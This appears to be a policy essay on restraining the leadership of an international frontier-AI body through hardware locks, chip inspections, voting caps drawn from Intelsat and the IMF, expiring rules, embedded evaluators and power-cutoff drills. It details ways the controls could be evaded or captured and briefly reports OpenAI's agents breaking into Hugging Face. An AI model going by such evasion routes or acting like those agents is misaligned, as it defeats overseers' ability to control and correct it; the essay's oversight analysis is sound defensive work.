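Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to get a trustworthy design. Adapting commercial security chips would be fastest, but their makers work under time pressure and do not design them to resist governments. Anyone could examine an open design, and projects such as OpenTitan already produce open security chips. But a subtle weakness can survive public inspection. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. A joint design team whose members had to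 justify every choice to each other would make this kind of sabotage harder.

If members distrusted each other, two blocs could each build a security processor for the same device. Data would pass through both processors, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be useless unless the other had the same one. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the device's cost to 10 percent. For an AI body, the teams building the two processors should come from different member states, and neither should work for the leadership or its contractor.

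Chip factories need monitoring too. Ansari thinks that even a powerful state could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so the larger danger is a back door inserted during design or manufacture that spreads to every chip. Inspectors could take finished chips apart to look for one. If 1,000 chips had been altered and inspectors examined one in every thousand chips at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip.

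The same inspection would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single altered chip. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, while secretly training a new one would take a great many. Random inspection therefore protects much better against forbidden training than against theft. To prevent theft, members would need cameras, seals and their own guards around the machines that hold the weights.

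Aarne and Petrie would also give independent researchers random samples to try to break into. An AI body's members could pay for this and give the researchers the best AI available to them. But if the body's own AI were much better, its leadership might find a flaw first and keep it secret until a dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger among states: a government that has found a way round the locks could refuse to sign the update that would repair them. The director of an AI body would have no signature to withhold, but if updates needed every founder's signature, one friendly government could block the repair on the director's behalf.

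At least one lock should contain no software, so that the body's AI cannot open it by exploiting a flaw in code. It could be a manual power switch outside the data centre, controlled by the host country's electricity company. The body's leadership could still bribe or persuade the switch's operators, so member states would need their own representatives there as well.

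## Keeping the body dependent on its members without letting one of them capture it

A government that can cut the power to an AI body's data centre can stop a disobedient director, but it can also threaten a shutdown to dictate to an obedient one. Most of the other ways to restrain the body's leadership have the same flaw. A member that pays most of the budget can withhold money to stop a rebellion by the leadership or to get a policy it wants, and a member with a majority of the votes can dismiss a director whether or not the director is doing the job well.

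Protections against a powerful member have the opposite drawback, because they can also shield the body from its members as a whole. Immunities keep a host's police away from property that belongs to all the members, but also away from a director who refuses to leave. Reserves large enough to outlast one government's boycott can also help the body outlast a boycott by all the others. If all members must agree before anyone cuts the power, no government can bully the body alone, but any government can protect the body's director by refusing to agree.

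### Dependence on many members and on no single one

The charter should make the leadership depend on a broad coalition of members but not on any particular one. No single member should be able to stop or command the body, and the other members should be able to stop it even if the most powerful member does not join them.

For votes, this aim sets a limit on the largest member's share. Let w be that share and q the share of votes needed to restrain the leadership, for example by dismissing the director. The largest member cannot act alone if w is less than q. The others can act without it if their combined share, 1 − w, is at least q. Both hold only if

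w < q ≤ 1 − w

To prevent any one member from dismissing the director or keeping the director in office alone, each member must hold less than half of the votes. If dismissal takes two-thirds of the votes, a member can hold at most one third. No threshold works if a member holds 52 percent. That member could dismiss the director alone if the threshold were 50 percent, and could block a dismissal alone if it were 60 percent.

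Letting one member block a decision is less of a problem when the decision would allow the body to do something new, such as release a model. If the release is blocked, the body continues as before, although the member can demand favours for its consent. Letting one member block the director's dismissal is more of a problem, because that member could then keep the director in office.

Suppose five members each provide a fifth of the budget, and the body can run on four-fifths of it but not on three-fifths. One member that stops paying would cause some hardship, but it would take two to stop the work. Funding under the draft treaty would be far more concentrated. Founding members would invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would supply 52 of the first 67 units of capital, or 78 percent. The body also needs a rule against extra gifts. Otherwise, whatever the budget rules,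 a rich member could keep funding a director after everyone else had stopped paying.

The important staff permissions are those to retrain the models and change their instructions. If five officials from five countries held these permissions and a change needed approval from any three, no government could force or block a change through its own citizen alone. This works only if the five governments don't normally act together.

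Spreading the data centres over several countries stops one host from shutting everything down. But members would also need a control that reaches every site, such as expiring chip licences, in case a host friendly to the body keeps its own site running.

### The draft treaty's votes

Forethought's draft treaty would give the United States 52 percent of the equity, enough to decide any ordinary vote alone, presumably including a vote to dismiss the director. The other eight founders would together hold 15 percent, countries in good standing 10 percent, and later buyers 23 percent.

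Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders hold 15 points between them, so the nine together would have a third of a point more than they need. If the eight held equal shares and one refused, the remaining founders would need support from other countries.

The United States could pass major decisions alone if enough of the equity carried no vote. It holds 52 of the 100 points, which would give it the required two-thirds if at least 22 of the other points didn't count. The treaty gives companies no vote, and it does not specify how to count equity that nobody has bought yet.

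The 10 percent for countries in good standing may not get them board seats either. The note gives seats only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. Half of the 10 percent is divided equally between countries and half by population, so even India would get only about 1 percent, and it would have invested nothing for that share.

| Equity that carries votes | Points | US share of the vote |
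|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying the whole 23 percent | 100 | 52.0% |
| All except the share for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% |
| All except the 23 percent, because companies bought it or nobody has yet | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% |

The third row could describe the body's first day. The United States might have two-thirds of the vote before any later investor bought a share, and it could use that majority to preserve its control. The treaty's major decisions include excluding a country that is willing to invest, deciding which countries are in good standing, and amending the treaty itself. The United States could turn away countries that wanted to buy equity, sell to companies instead, and then rewrite any rule it disliked.

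A drafter could prevent this by restoring the requirement that six of the nine founders separately approve major decisions, which is in Forethought's note but not in the treaty text. A drafter could also define the majority as two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries a vote. With either correction, the United States could no longer pass major decisions alone, but it could still block them and decide alone whether the director stayed.

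### Two rules from the original Intelsat

The satellite organization on which Forethought based its treaty used two voting systems, and both would protect smaller members better than the treaty text does.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting system Intelsat adopted in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then pass a decision with their votes alone, and the European members could delay it but not block it.

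If this rule applied to the draft treaty, with all equity voting and the eight smaller founders holding equal shares, the United States would need the support of seven of those eight, or five after 60 days. Votes from other countries could replace some of theirs. The United States could not decide alone, however much equity companies bought, but nobody could remove a director without its agreement.

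The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, went further. Its article on the board of governors, reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, capped each governor at 40 percent of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares.

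If the draft treaty's nine founders formed such a board, the American share would fall from 77.6 to 40 percent, and the other eight would have 7.5 percent each if their shares were equal. The United States could pass a decision with four allies, since 40 + 4 × 7.5 = 70. Without the United States, the other eight would have only 60 percent, but any six of them could pass a decision by the second route.

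| Rule for an important decision | Could the United States pass it alone? | Could the others pass it against the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty text, two-thirds of votes | Yes, if 22 points of equity carry no vote | No |
| Forethought's note, two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No | No |
| Intelsat, 1964 | No, it needs another 12.5 percent | No |
| Intelsat, 1973, with nine governors | No, it needs four others | Yes, any six of the other eight |

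Only the 1973 rule meets the aim, and it has two weaknesses. First, the United States and its four intelligence partners could pass anything together, so the charter would have to require at least one vote from outside that group. Second, the rule's second route to passing a decision becomes less useful as the board grows. Four refusals always block it, and the United States would more easily find three governors to join it in refusing on a board of twenty, about the size intended for Intelsat's, than on a board of nine.

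Intelsat's 1973 rule for a quorum, the attendance needed for a valid meeting, is also worth copying. The board could meet without its largest member if all but three governors attended. Without such a rule, a member with 40 percent of the votes could prevent a dismissal by staying away.

Intelsat also divided authority between two organs. According to the treaty text published by the United Nations (1981), its assembly gave each country one vote and had a say in appointing the director general, while its board voted by share. Neither could interfere with the other's powers. An AI body could give its assembly the power to remove a director whom the largest shareholder protected. Intelsat's assembly normally met only every two years, which would be much too slow for an AI body, but a third of the members could call an extra meeting.

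The United States might refuse to join a body that eight smaller countries could run against its wishes. One compromise would limit the second route to decisions that restrain the leadership, such as a dismissal, an audit or a temporary pause. The United States would keep its veto over new models and large contracts but could not protect a director from the other members.

Intelsat's history offers some hope that a dominant member will accept less power over time. The United States had the technology to build the satellite system alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. It got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and nine years later it accepted the 40 percent cap. COMSAT, the company it had created to run the system, also gave up its role as manager.

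The smaller members of an AI body could not count on the same result. The draft treaty also promises permanent arrangements later, but these could come as late as five years after the body develops AGI. By then the United States might not need its partners, which would have given up their own frontier training. The smaller members should therefore insist that the cap apply from the start, or from a date that does not depend on AGI.

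### Influence behind the formal rules

A voting cap would not prevent capture if the largest member could get its way without a vote. The best evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on conditions such as limits on public borrowing. The United States has about 17 percent of the votes, far too few to approve a loan alone.

In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone (2008) analysed the IMF's records of its programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. In an average month, a borrower faced conditions in six of 19 categories. Stone used American foreign aid as a sign of a country's importance to Washington. Among borrowers that urgently needed money and had capable governments, an increase in aid of one standard deviation went with conditions in about four categories instead of six. Countries that were less vulnerable than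 the average borrower got no such reduction.

Stone concludes that the United States usually leaves the IMF's staff alone but takes temporary control when an important ally is in trouble. Aid is only an indirect measure of influence, and countries that receive a lot of aid differ from others in many ways. Stone controlled for wealth, government capacity and other differences, and argues that a hidden difference would be unlikely to have an effect only when a country was vulnerable. Other researchers disagree about how much influence the United States has and how much of it comes from the formal rules.

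Stone also tested whether the IMF behaves like a bureaucracy out of control. If it did, it should impose the most conditions on the countries that need its money most, because they could not refuse. Stone found no such pattern. In the IMF, capture by the strongest member was therefore a more serious problem than rebellion by the staff. But the IMF's managers could not replace their staff with AI or use it to outthink their members, so this finding is weak evidence of how the leaders of an AI body would behave.

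The methods of influence are more likely to carry over. The IMF's managing director decides what to propose, and the board almost always approves it unanimously. Board members may not amend loan agreements and don't see the instructions that staff take into negotiations. Stone calls these rules back doors for the United States, although they seem to protect the staff from governments. American officials questioned negotiators before and after their trips to Latin America, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the largest rescues, including those of Mexico and South Korea. Most other members left this work to the United States because they rarely expected to disagree. Having the IMF's headquarters in Washington also helped the Americans. They had this influence even though the IMF's head has always been a European, so a rule about the director's nationality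 would probably not be enough.

An AI body would have more secrets than the IMF, and fewer governments would be able to understand them. If only one member had experts who could read a safety report, the staff would naturally discuss it with them first. That member could then ask for an early copy of a model, or for a weaker test before a friendly company received the model. Companies may gain from this kind of influence. In *Multinational Banks and IMF Conditionality*, Dang and Stone found about 29 percent more American mergers and acquisitions in the financial sector of countries whose IMF programmes included financial conditions. The effect on other countries' firms was much weaker. This would give other members a reason to suspect that Washington wrote the conditions for its banks, though it does not prove that it did.

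The problem is worse for an AI body than for the IMF. Stone thinks other powerful states tolerate American intervention in the IMF because they share America's long-term goals and disagree only about exceptions. Where members expect a lasting conflict, as in trade, they delegate less. Frontier AI has military uses, so disagreements among an AI body's members could last. An exception might also be impossible to reverse. A government that took control of the IMF for a month to rescue an ally's currency would give control back, but after a month in control of an AI body it could leave with the model weights.

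In a later book, Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, traces informal power to outside options. A state that could do well without an organization can ask for exceptions, because the others want it to stay. Where no single member dominates, as in the European Union, a handful of large members share this influence. A charter can't remove the largest member's outside options, but it can make their use visible:

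- The leadership gives every board member the same documents at the same time.
- It keeps a log, open to all members, of its contacts with governments.
- The board records how each member voted, even when nobody objects.
- Members jointly pay for a technical office that advises the smaller ones.

Equal access would increase the risk of leaks. The IMF withholds its negotiating instructions from its board partly because a board member could reveal them to the borrower. An AI body could show members sensitive material only in a secure reading room, but it should not exempt its largest member from that rule. If unanimous votes became routine while one government's officials met the director far more often than other governments' officials did, the formal rules would no longer describe who was in charge.

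### Independence with a narrow mandate

Another answer to the dilemma is to give officials a great deal of independence but only a narrow task, which central banks show can be done safely. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, even if that causes inflation later. Many countries have therefore given the decision to officials with long terms, a published goal and protection from dismissal over policy.

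In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no measurable loss of growth. The comparison can't show that independence caused the low inflation, because voters who dislike inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent bank. In a 1992 study of about 70 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the bank's governor predicted inflation better. A charter that protects an official may therefore achieve little if governments ignore it.

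These findings about central banks apply only to small parts of an AI body. Anyone can compare inflation with a target every month, but no single number measures how wisely a director is developing AI. A central bank also has few tools, and a national parliament can change the law that governs it. New Zealand's 1989 law let the government override the bank's inflation goal, but only in public and for a limited time. An AI body's leadership would have an unusually powerful tool and a broad task, so similar independence would free the leadership from the member states without giving them a way to judge its work.

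Even a central bank's narrow mandate can involve large political choices. Stone notes that the US Federal Reserve, which is legally independent of the president, helped contain the financial crisis in 2008 and 2009 by lending freely to Europe and South Korea.

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the closest parallel for a body with many member states. No national central bank governor has more than one vote on interest rates, however large the country, and the governors take turns voting, so even Germany's sometimes has none. This protects the bank from capture by its largest member. But governments can change the ECB's basic rules only by amending a treaty, which needs every member state's consent, so it is harder to overrule than a national central bank. Few governments would let a body that is so hard to overrule control frontier AI, even though Europeans accept one that sets interest rates.

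A charter could give this kind of independence to officials who can only check or refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a project run by the US government have a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject key decisions, particularly on training new models and giving AI systems more permissions. In an AI body, similar panels could judge safety tests or certify that a vote to dismiss the director was valid. Panelists could serve single terms of, say, six years, with no more than one from any country. A mistaken or captured panel could still block useful work, so a large majority of member states should be able to overrule it in public.

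### Four ways to organize frontier AI

The dilemma looks different if an international body is only one option for controlling frontier AI. Four arrangements have serious supporters, and each would make its leaders answerable to different people.

| Arrangement | Who could restrain the leadership | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition | The US government, and allies that control chip supplies | The US government |
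| Partnership of middle powers | Several members together | Its two or three largest members, or the United States through chip supplies |
| Several competing projects | Rival projects, customers and each host government | Each host government, or a project's own leaders |
| Companies with shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, courts and the host government | The host government, or founders with extra votes |

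A US-led coalition has the chips, the companies and the power to enforce its decisions. Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington would otherwise go ahead alone. Belfield expects an even more unequal arrangement, in which allies are consulted but have no formal vote. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States gets first access. The allies could protect themselves mainly by complaining or leaving. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and start their own project, but Belfield doubts that Asian allies would risk losing American military protection.

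Belfield still prefers this to a purely national or private project. He ranks it first of the three on five qualities, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. Allies would at least have to be told about large training runs, which would make secret ones harder. This is an advantage over an American project with no partners, but it does little to prevent capture, because allies could know about a decision and still be unable to stop it.

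In a partnership of middle powers, votes could easily keep the body dependent on its members without letting one of them capture it, since no member would hold close to half. Abecassis and colleagues add that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. But Abecassis and colleagues also want quick decisions and operational autonomy for the leadership, to avoid the slow consensus that has held back other joint projects. That autonomy would give the leadership more room to act on its own when the members disagreed more.

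The partnership's greater weakness is its dependence on the United States, which has no vote in it but could stop it from growing. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that computing power in practice means American-designed chips. Their plan counts on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Together these might have 500,000 chips, while Epoch AI attributes the equivalent of 1.7 million older H100 chips to OpenAI.

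Supporters of several competing projects want rivals to restrain each project, since its board might fail to. Customers could leave a project that mistreated them, and no single project's leaders would control all of the best AI. The objection is that competition leaves less time for safety, which is why Forethought wants at least a short monopoly.

They disagree about whether the other projects could contain one that was captured by someone who wants to dominate them. Suppose each of three independent projects has a 10 percent chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 27 percent, and the chance that all three are is 0.1 percent. If the remaining projects can contain a captured one, competition is much safer than a monopoly with a 10 percent risk. If one captured project can quickly overpower the rest, competition is almost three times as dangerous as the monopoly.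 To be independent, the projects also have to be in different countries. A single government can restrict more than one company's models, as the US government did to Anthropic's and OpenAI's in 2026.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes building on existing companies. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any single country. Each company's host government would regulate it but promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than a new treaty, and that wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would have personal reasons to defend it.

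He also thinks shareholding would be less unequal than an American state project, which would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. He estimates a Gini index (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. Both figures are extremely high, and poor people would have almost no say under either arrangement.

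Shares can also separate profits from control. In Bostrom's example, one class of shares carries one vote each and another, partly for founders, carries 1,000. If the founders' only shares were 1,000-vote shares making up 1 percent of the total, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Limiting each country's shares would not prevent this, so the limit would have to apply to votes as well. Shareholders with enough votes to restrain a director who lost money might still not restrain one who ignored safety limits and made them rich.

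The host government could still break its promise. Bostrom admits that AI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they employ few people and might earn enormous profits. He suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries keys, so that the machines would stop if too few of those countries kept sending approval. An intergovernmental body would need much the same protections, and a company would have to persuade the same governments to provide them.

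None of the four arrangements meets the aim as its supporters describe it. A US-led coalition has the supplies it needs but gives one member too much power, while a partnership of middle powers divides power well but depends on outside supplies. If a drafter expects the United States to take part, the most promising combination is to require American consent for new projects and to let members restrain the leadership by a vote in which each member has one vote. The smaller members would have to demand these terms before they handed over their chips, money and engineers.

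## Renewing and checking the safeguards as the AI improves

A charter that restrains an AI body's leadership when governments sign it may no longer do so five years later. At signing, the body needs its members' money, chips and engineers. If it succeeds, it will have its own customers, its AI will do more of the engineers' work, and each member will find it harder to leave. Members who postpone a difficult question will therefore usually have less leverage when they settle it.

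The member states can't settle everything at the start, because nobody knows yet what the AI will be able to do. Forethought therefore recommends a temporary arrangement, and expects people to design better permanent institutions later with the help of AGI and superintelligence. But the body would run that AI, so its leaders could influence the advice members got about whether to renew the leaders' own powers.

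### Rules that expire and rules that last

A deadlock among members helps a rule's opponents if the rule expires unless members renew it, and its supporters if it lasts until they repeal it.

| Provision | Deadlock if it expires | Deadlock if it lasts | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train a larger model | The project stops | The leadership keeps the permission even if it has misused it | Expires |
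| Emergency powers | Normal rules return | The emergency becomes permanent | Expires |
| Audits and divided keys | The leadership escapes the check | The check continues | Lasts |
| Extra votes for the largest member | Its share falls to a fixed lower level | It keeps its advantage | Expires |
| The whole charter | Whoever holds the chips and weights keeps them | The present terms continue | Neither |

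In general, the leadership's powers should expire unless members renew them, while the restraints on it should stay in force without renewal. If members had to renew a safeguard every quarter, and had a 95 percent chance of agreeing each time, the safeguard would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting five years. Powers that expire would lapse by accident just as often, so the rules could let a simple majority extend them once for a short period.

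A restraint can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The draft treaty limits members' own training runs to 10²⁷ calculations. Forethought mentions a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year as an example of what an intelligence explosion might bring. After such a gain, a run at the limit could produce a model that would once have taken 10³² calculations. The body is allowed to change the limit, but a deadlocked board would leave it where it was. The charter could instead lower the limit on a fixed timetable unless members voted to keep it, although a lower limit would make it harder for members to leave.

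The charter needs fallback terms that take effect if members have not agreed by the deadline, such as a 40 percent cap on any member's votes and no larger training runs until they do. Letting the draft treaty as a whole either continue or lapse during a deadlock would not work. The United States would keep its 52 percent of the votes if the treaty continued, and would have half the chips on its soil, and probably the contractor too, if it lapsed.

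Suppose the present terms are worth 10 to the largest member, fairer terms are worth 7, and walking out is worth 5. That member will stall if a deadlock leaves the present terms in place, but will accept the fairer terms if a deadlock triggers fallback terms worth 6. If the body's success raises the value of walking out to 8, however, the member will leave rather than accept 7, so the fallback has to take effect before walking out becomes worth more than the fairer terms.

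### How Intelsat's members renegotiated

According to Forethought's history, Intelsat began with a temporary agreement that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed in August 1964. An American law had created COMSAT, the company that managed the system, two years earlier. The founders based votes on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. The American share started at 60.1 percent and shrank as countries joined, but a 17 percent cap on newcomers' combined votes kept it above half. The agreement also ruled out separate regional satellite systems.

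In return, the United States had to convene talks on a permanent agreement, which had to protect members' investments and give all of them a part in setting policy. Intelsat's governing committee, where the United States held most of the votes, reported on the alternatives in December 1968. Governments began negotiating in February 1969 and set up a separate committee to narrow the proposals. They eventually worked from a draft based on a compromise by Japan and Australia.

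Intelsat's members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of them had signed. It capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition lasting until 1979. It still described Intelsat as a single global system but included a procedure for setting up separate ones. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. By 2001 rich countries no longer supported an intergovernmental operator, and Intelsat became a private company.

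The renegotiation succeeded partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States tried to keep the temporary terms as long as possible, but it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of a type of satellite that could serve developing countries. By 1969 it had the global system it wanted, so it could accept less control. It still needed other countries' help, for instance to reserve radio frequencies for space.

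Several of these conditions may not hold for AI. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance were growing. Intelsat could replace its satellites, whereas an early choice about whom the AI obeys might matter far more than later votes. But the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology. Forethought notes that this could change once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would therefore be wise to deliver chips and equipment in stages, and to finish each round of negotiation before the next delivery.

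### Five years after AGI, or 2045

The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements no later than 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2030, the temporary terms could last until 2035. The treaty doesn't specify what happens if governments miss the deadline.

Forethought thinks automated AI research would probably make progress at least three times as fast for a while. If that pace lasted five years, it would bring at least 15 years of progress at the old rate. Nobody knows whether it would last that long. But Forethought thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during such rapid progress, and a few months could also be enough for a disobedient leadership to free the body from its member states.

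The countdown to the review might also start late. AI could take over most AI research well before it met the treaty's definition of AGI, which covers essentially all economically useful work. An expert committee would decide the date if necessary, but the treaty has no rule about who appoints it. A leadership that wanted to postpone the review could argue for years that its AI still failed at some kind of work.

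Members could instead hold a review every year, and another whenever the body asked to train a model with ten times as much computation as its largest so far. The second kind of review would come sooner if the technology advanced faster, and members could refuse the request until they had finished the review. They could also hold reviews when the body sells equity, since Forethought wants to sell the 23 percent reserved for later investors in stages to pay for successive training runs. New terms should apply provisionally as soon as members agree on a text, because Intelsat's took 21 months to come into force.

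The leadership should give evidence to these reviews but, unlike Intelsat's committee, should not write the list of options. Members could commission analyses from two separate teams, at least one of which uses AI that the body does not control. They could also let any member add a proposal, as Japan and Australia did.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Members also need information that does not come from the leadership. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a charter required action at a factor of two, the public wording would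 have hidden how close the company was to that threshold.

METR's access has grown quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, but made no redactions. On 15 October the company announced employee-like access for METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

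METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions from its November assessment, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where evidence was missing. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower:

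- **Transluce** has six weeks of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.
- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
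- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside check.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

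Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. METR's later findings answer part of this, since they suggested that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's access, even though it compares METR's staff to bank examiners, whose legal powers a bank cannot withdraw.

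An AI body's charter could give its assessors such powers. Members would rotate the assessors every few years so that they did not grow too close to the people they assessed. The leadership could object to an assessor on security grounds, but a panel it did not appoint would decide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The charter could therefore require the assessors' certificate for every new training run, so that a leadership that shut the assessors out would lose its permission to train.

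The assessors would also need to see models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a useful precedent. It assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks.

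The draft treaty provides for oversight of members' training but not of the body's own. Some of the best evidence of secret training by the body would come from outside companies. Electricity suppliers could report how much power each site drew, banks could report balances, and chipmakers could report deliveries. A secret training run that used a tenth of a one-gigawatt data centre for 30 days would consume 72,000 megawatt-hours. Meter readings would not show whether the electricity went to training or to serving customers, so assessors would compare electricity use with sales records and look for a gap.

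### An inspection schedule

A trigger has to leave members enough time to act:

trigger = danger level − monthly growth × (months between inspections + months needed to act)

In the earlier example of the dismissed director, cutting off money would fail if the body had more than about eight weeks of reserves. Suppose reserves grow by one week's spending every month, inspectors check monthly, and members need a month to act. The trigger for action should then be 8 − 1 × (1 + 1) = 6 weeks of reserves, or four weeks if reserves grow twice as fast.

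The values in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Support | What to measure | How often | Trigger | What members can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Weeks of spending covered by cash, credit and prepaid compute | Monthly | More than 6 | Refuse the next budget and reclaim the surplus |
| Staff | People who know about each large training run and can report it | Quarterly | Fewer than 30 | Withhold approval until the body fills the posts |
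| Enforcement | Guards per site, and tools for attacking other systems | Quarterly, unannounced | Any unexplained rise, or any such tool | Send in the host's police while they outnumber the guards |
| Compute | Largest share of chips in one country, including sites under construction | Quarterly | More than 25 percent | Refuse export licences for new chips there |
| Electricity | Days a site can run without the grid | Quarterly | More than 3 | Cut the power and remove the extra fuel |
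| Custody | Chips that can run the body's models without a valid licence | Monthly | Any | Stop the licensed chips, and search for copies of the weights |
| Public support | Share of benefits outside the agreed formula | Twice a year | More than 10 percent | Suspend discounts and gifts |
| Exit | How far each member's best substitute lags behind | Twice a year | More than 12 months | Demand an escrowed model before approving new training |

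Most of these measures track what the body needs from its members rather than how capable its AI is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A trigger tied to a test score could be useless within a year, because every new model might pass the test. Even the triggers in the table need a yearly review, and members should need more votes to loosen a trigger than to tighten it.

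### Practising a cutoff

Inspectors can confirm that a power switch exists without learning whether members could use it in time. Twice a year, members could pick one site and withhold something from it:

- **Keys.** Members refuse to renew the licences for the site's chips, and assessors check whether any chips keep working after the licences expire.
- **Funds.** The body's banks block the site's payments for a week. If its suppliers get paid anyway, the body has money that members didn't know about.
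- **Power.** The host country's electricity company disconnects the site for a day, and assessors record how long the machines keep running.

The drill should be timed from the request for a vote, because governments may take longer to agree than engineers take to flip a switch. If the whole process takes longer than the leadership would need to finish a forbidden project, the members have failed and should approve no larger training runs until they pass.

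Shutting down a one-gigawatt data centre for a day would waste about $23 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year. Hospitals and other essential users could move to another site or model beforehand. If they can't, members will learn that their threat to cut the power is not believable, and can start to fix that before a real dispute.

Frequent drills matter most when several controls have to work together. Suppose all five host countries must cut the power at once, and each country's switch has a 2 percent chance of developing a hidden fault every month. A year after the last test, the chance that all five still worked would be only 30 percent. Three months after a test, it would be 74 percent. Testing one site at a time would leave long gaps between tests at each site, so engineers should also check every switch each quarter without cutting the power.

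A leadership that planned to rebel would probably cooperate with every drill, so members could make the drills harder by hiring engineers to try to keep the site running despite the members' orders. Each host also learns from the drills how to shut down a site alone, so the charter should allow them only after a vote and require the host to restore the supply at a fixed time. If the leadership learns the dates in advance, or persuades members to test the same small site every year, members will learn little from the drills about what would happen in a real dispute.
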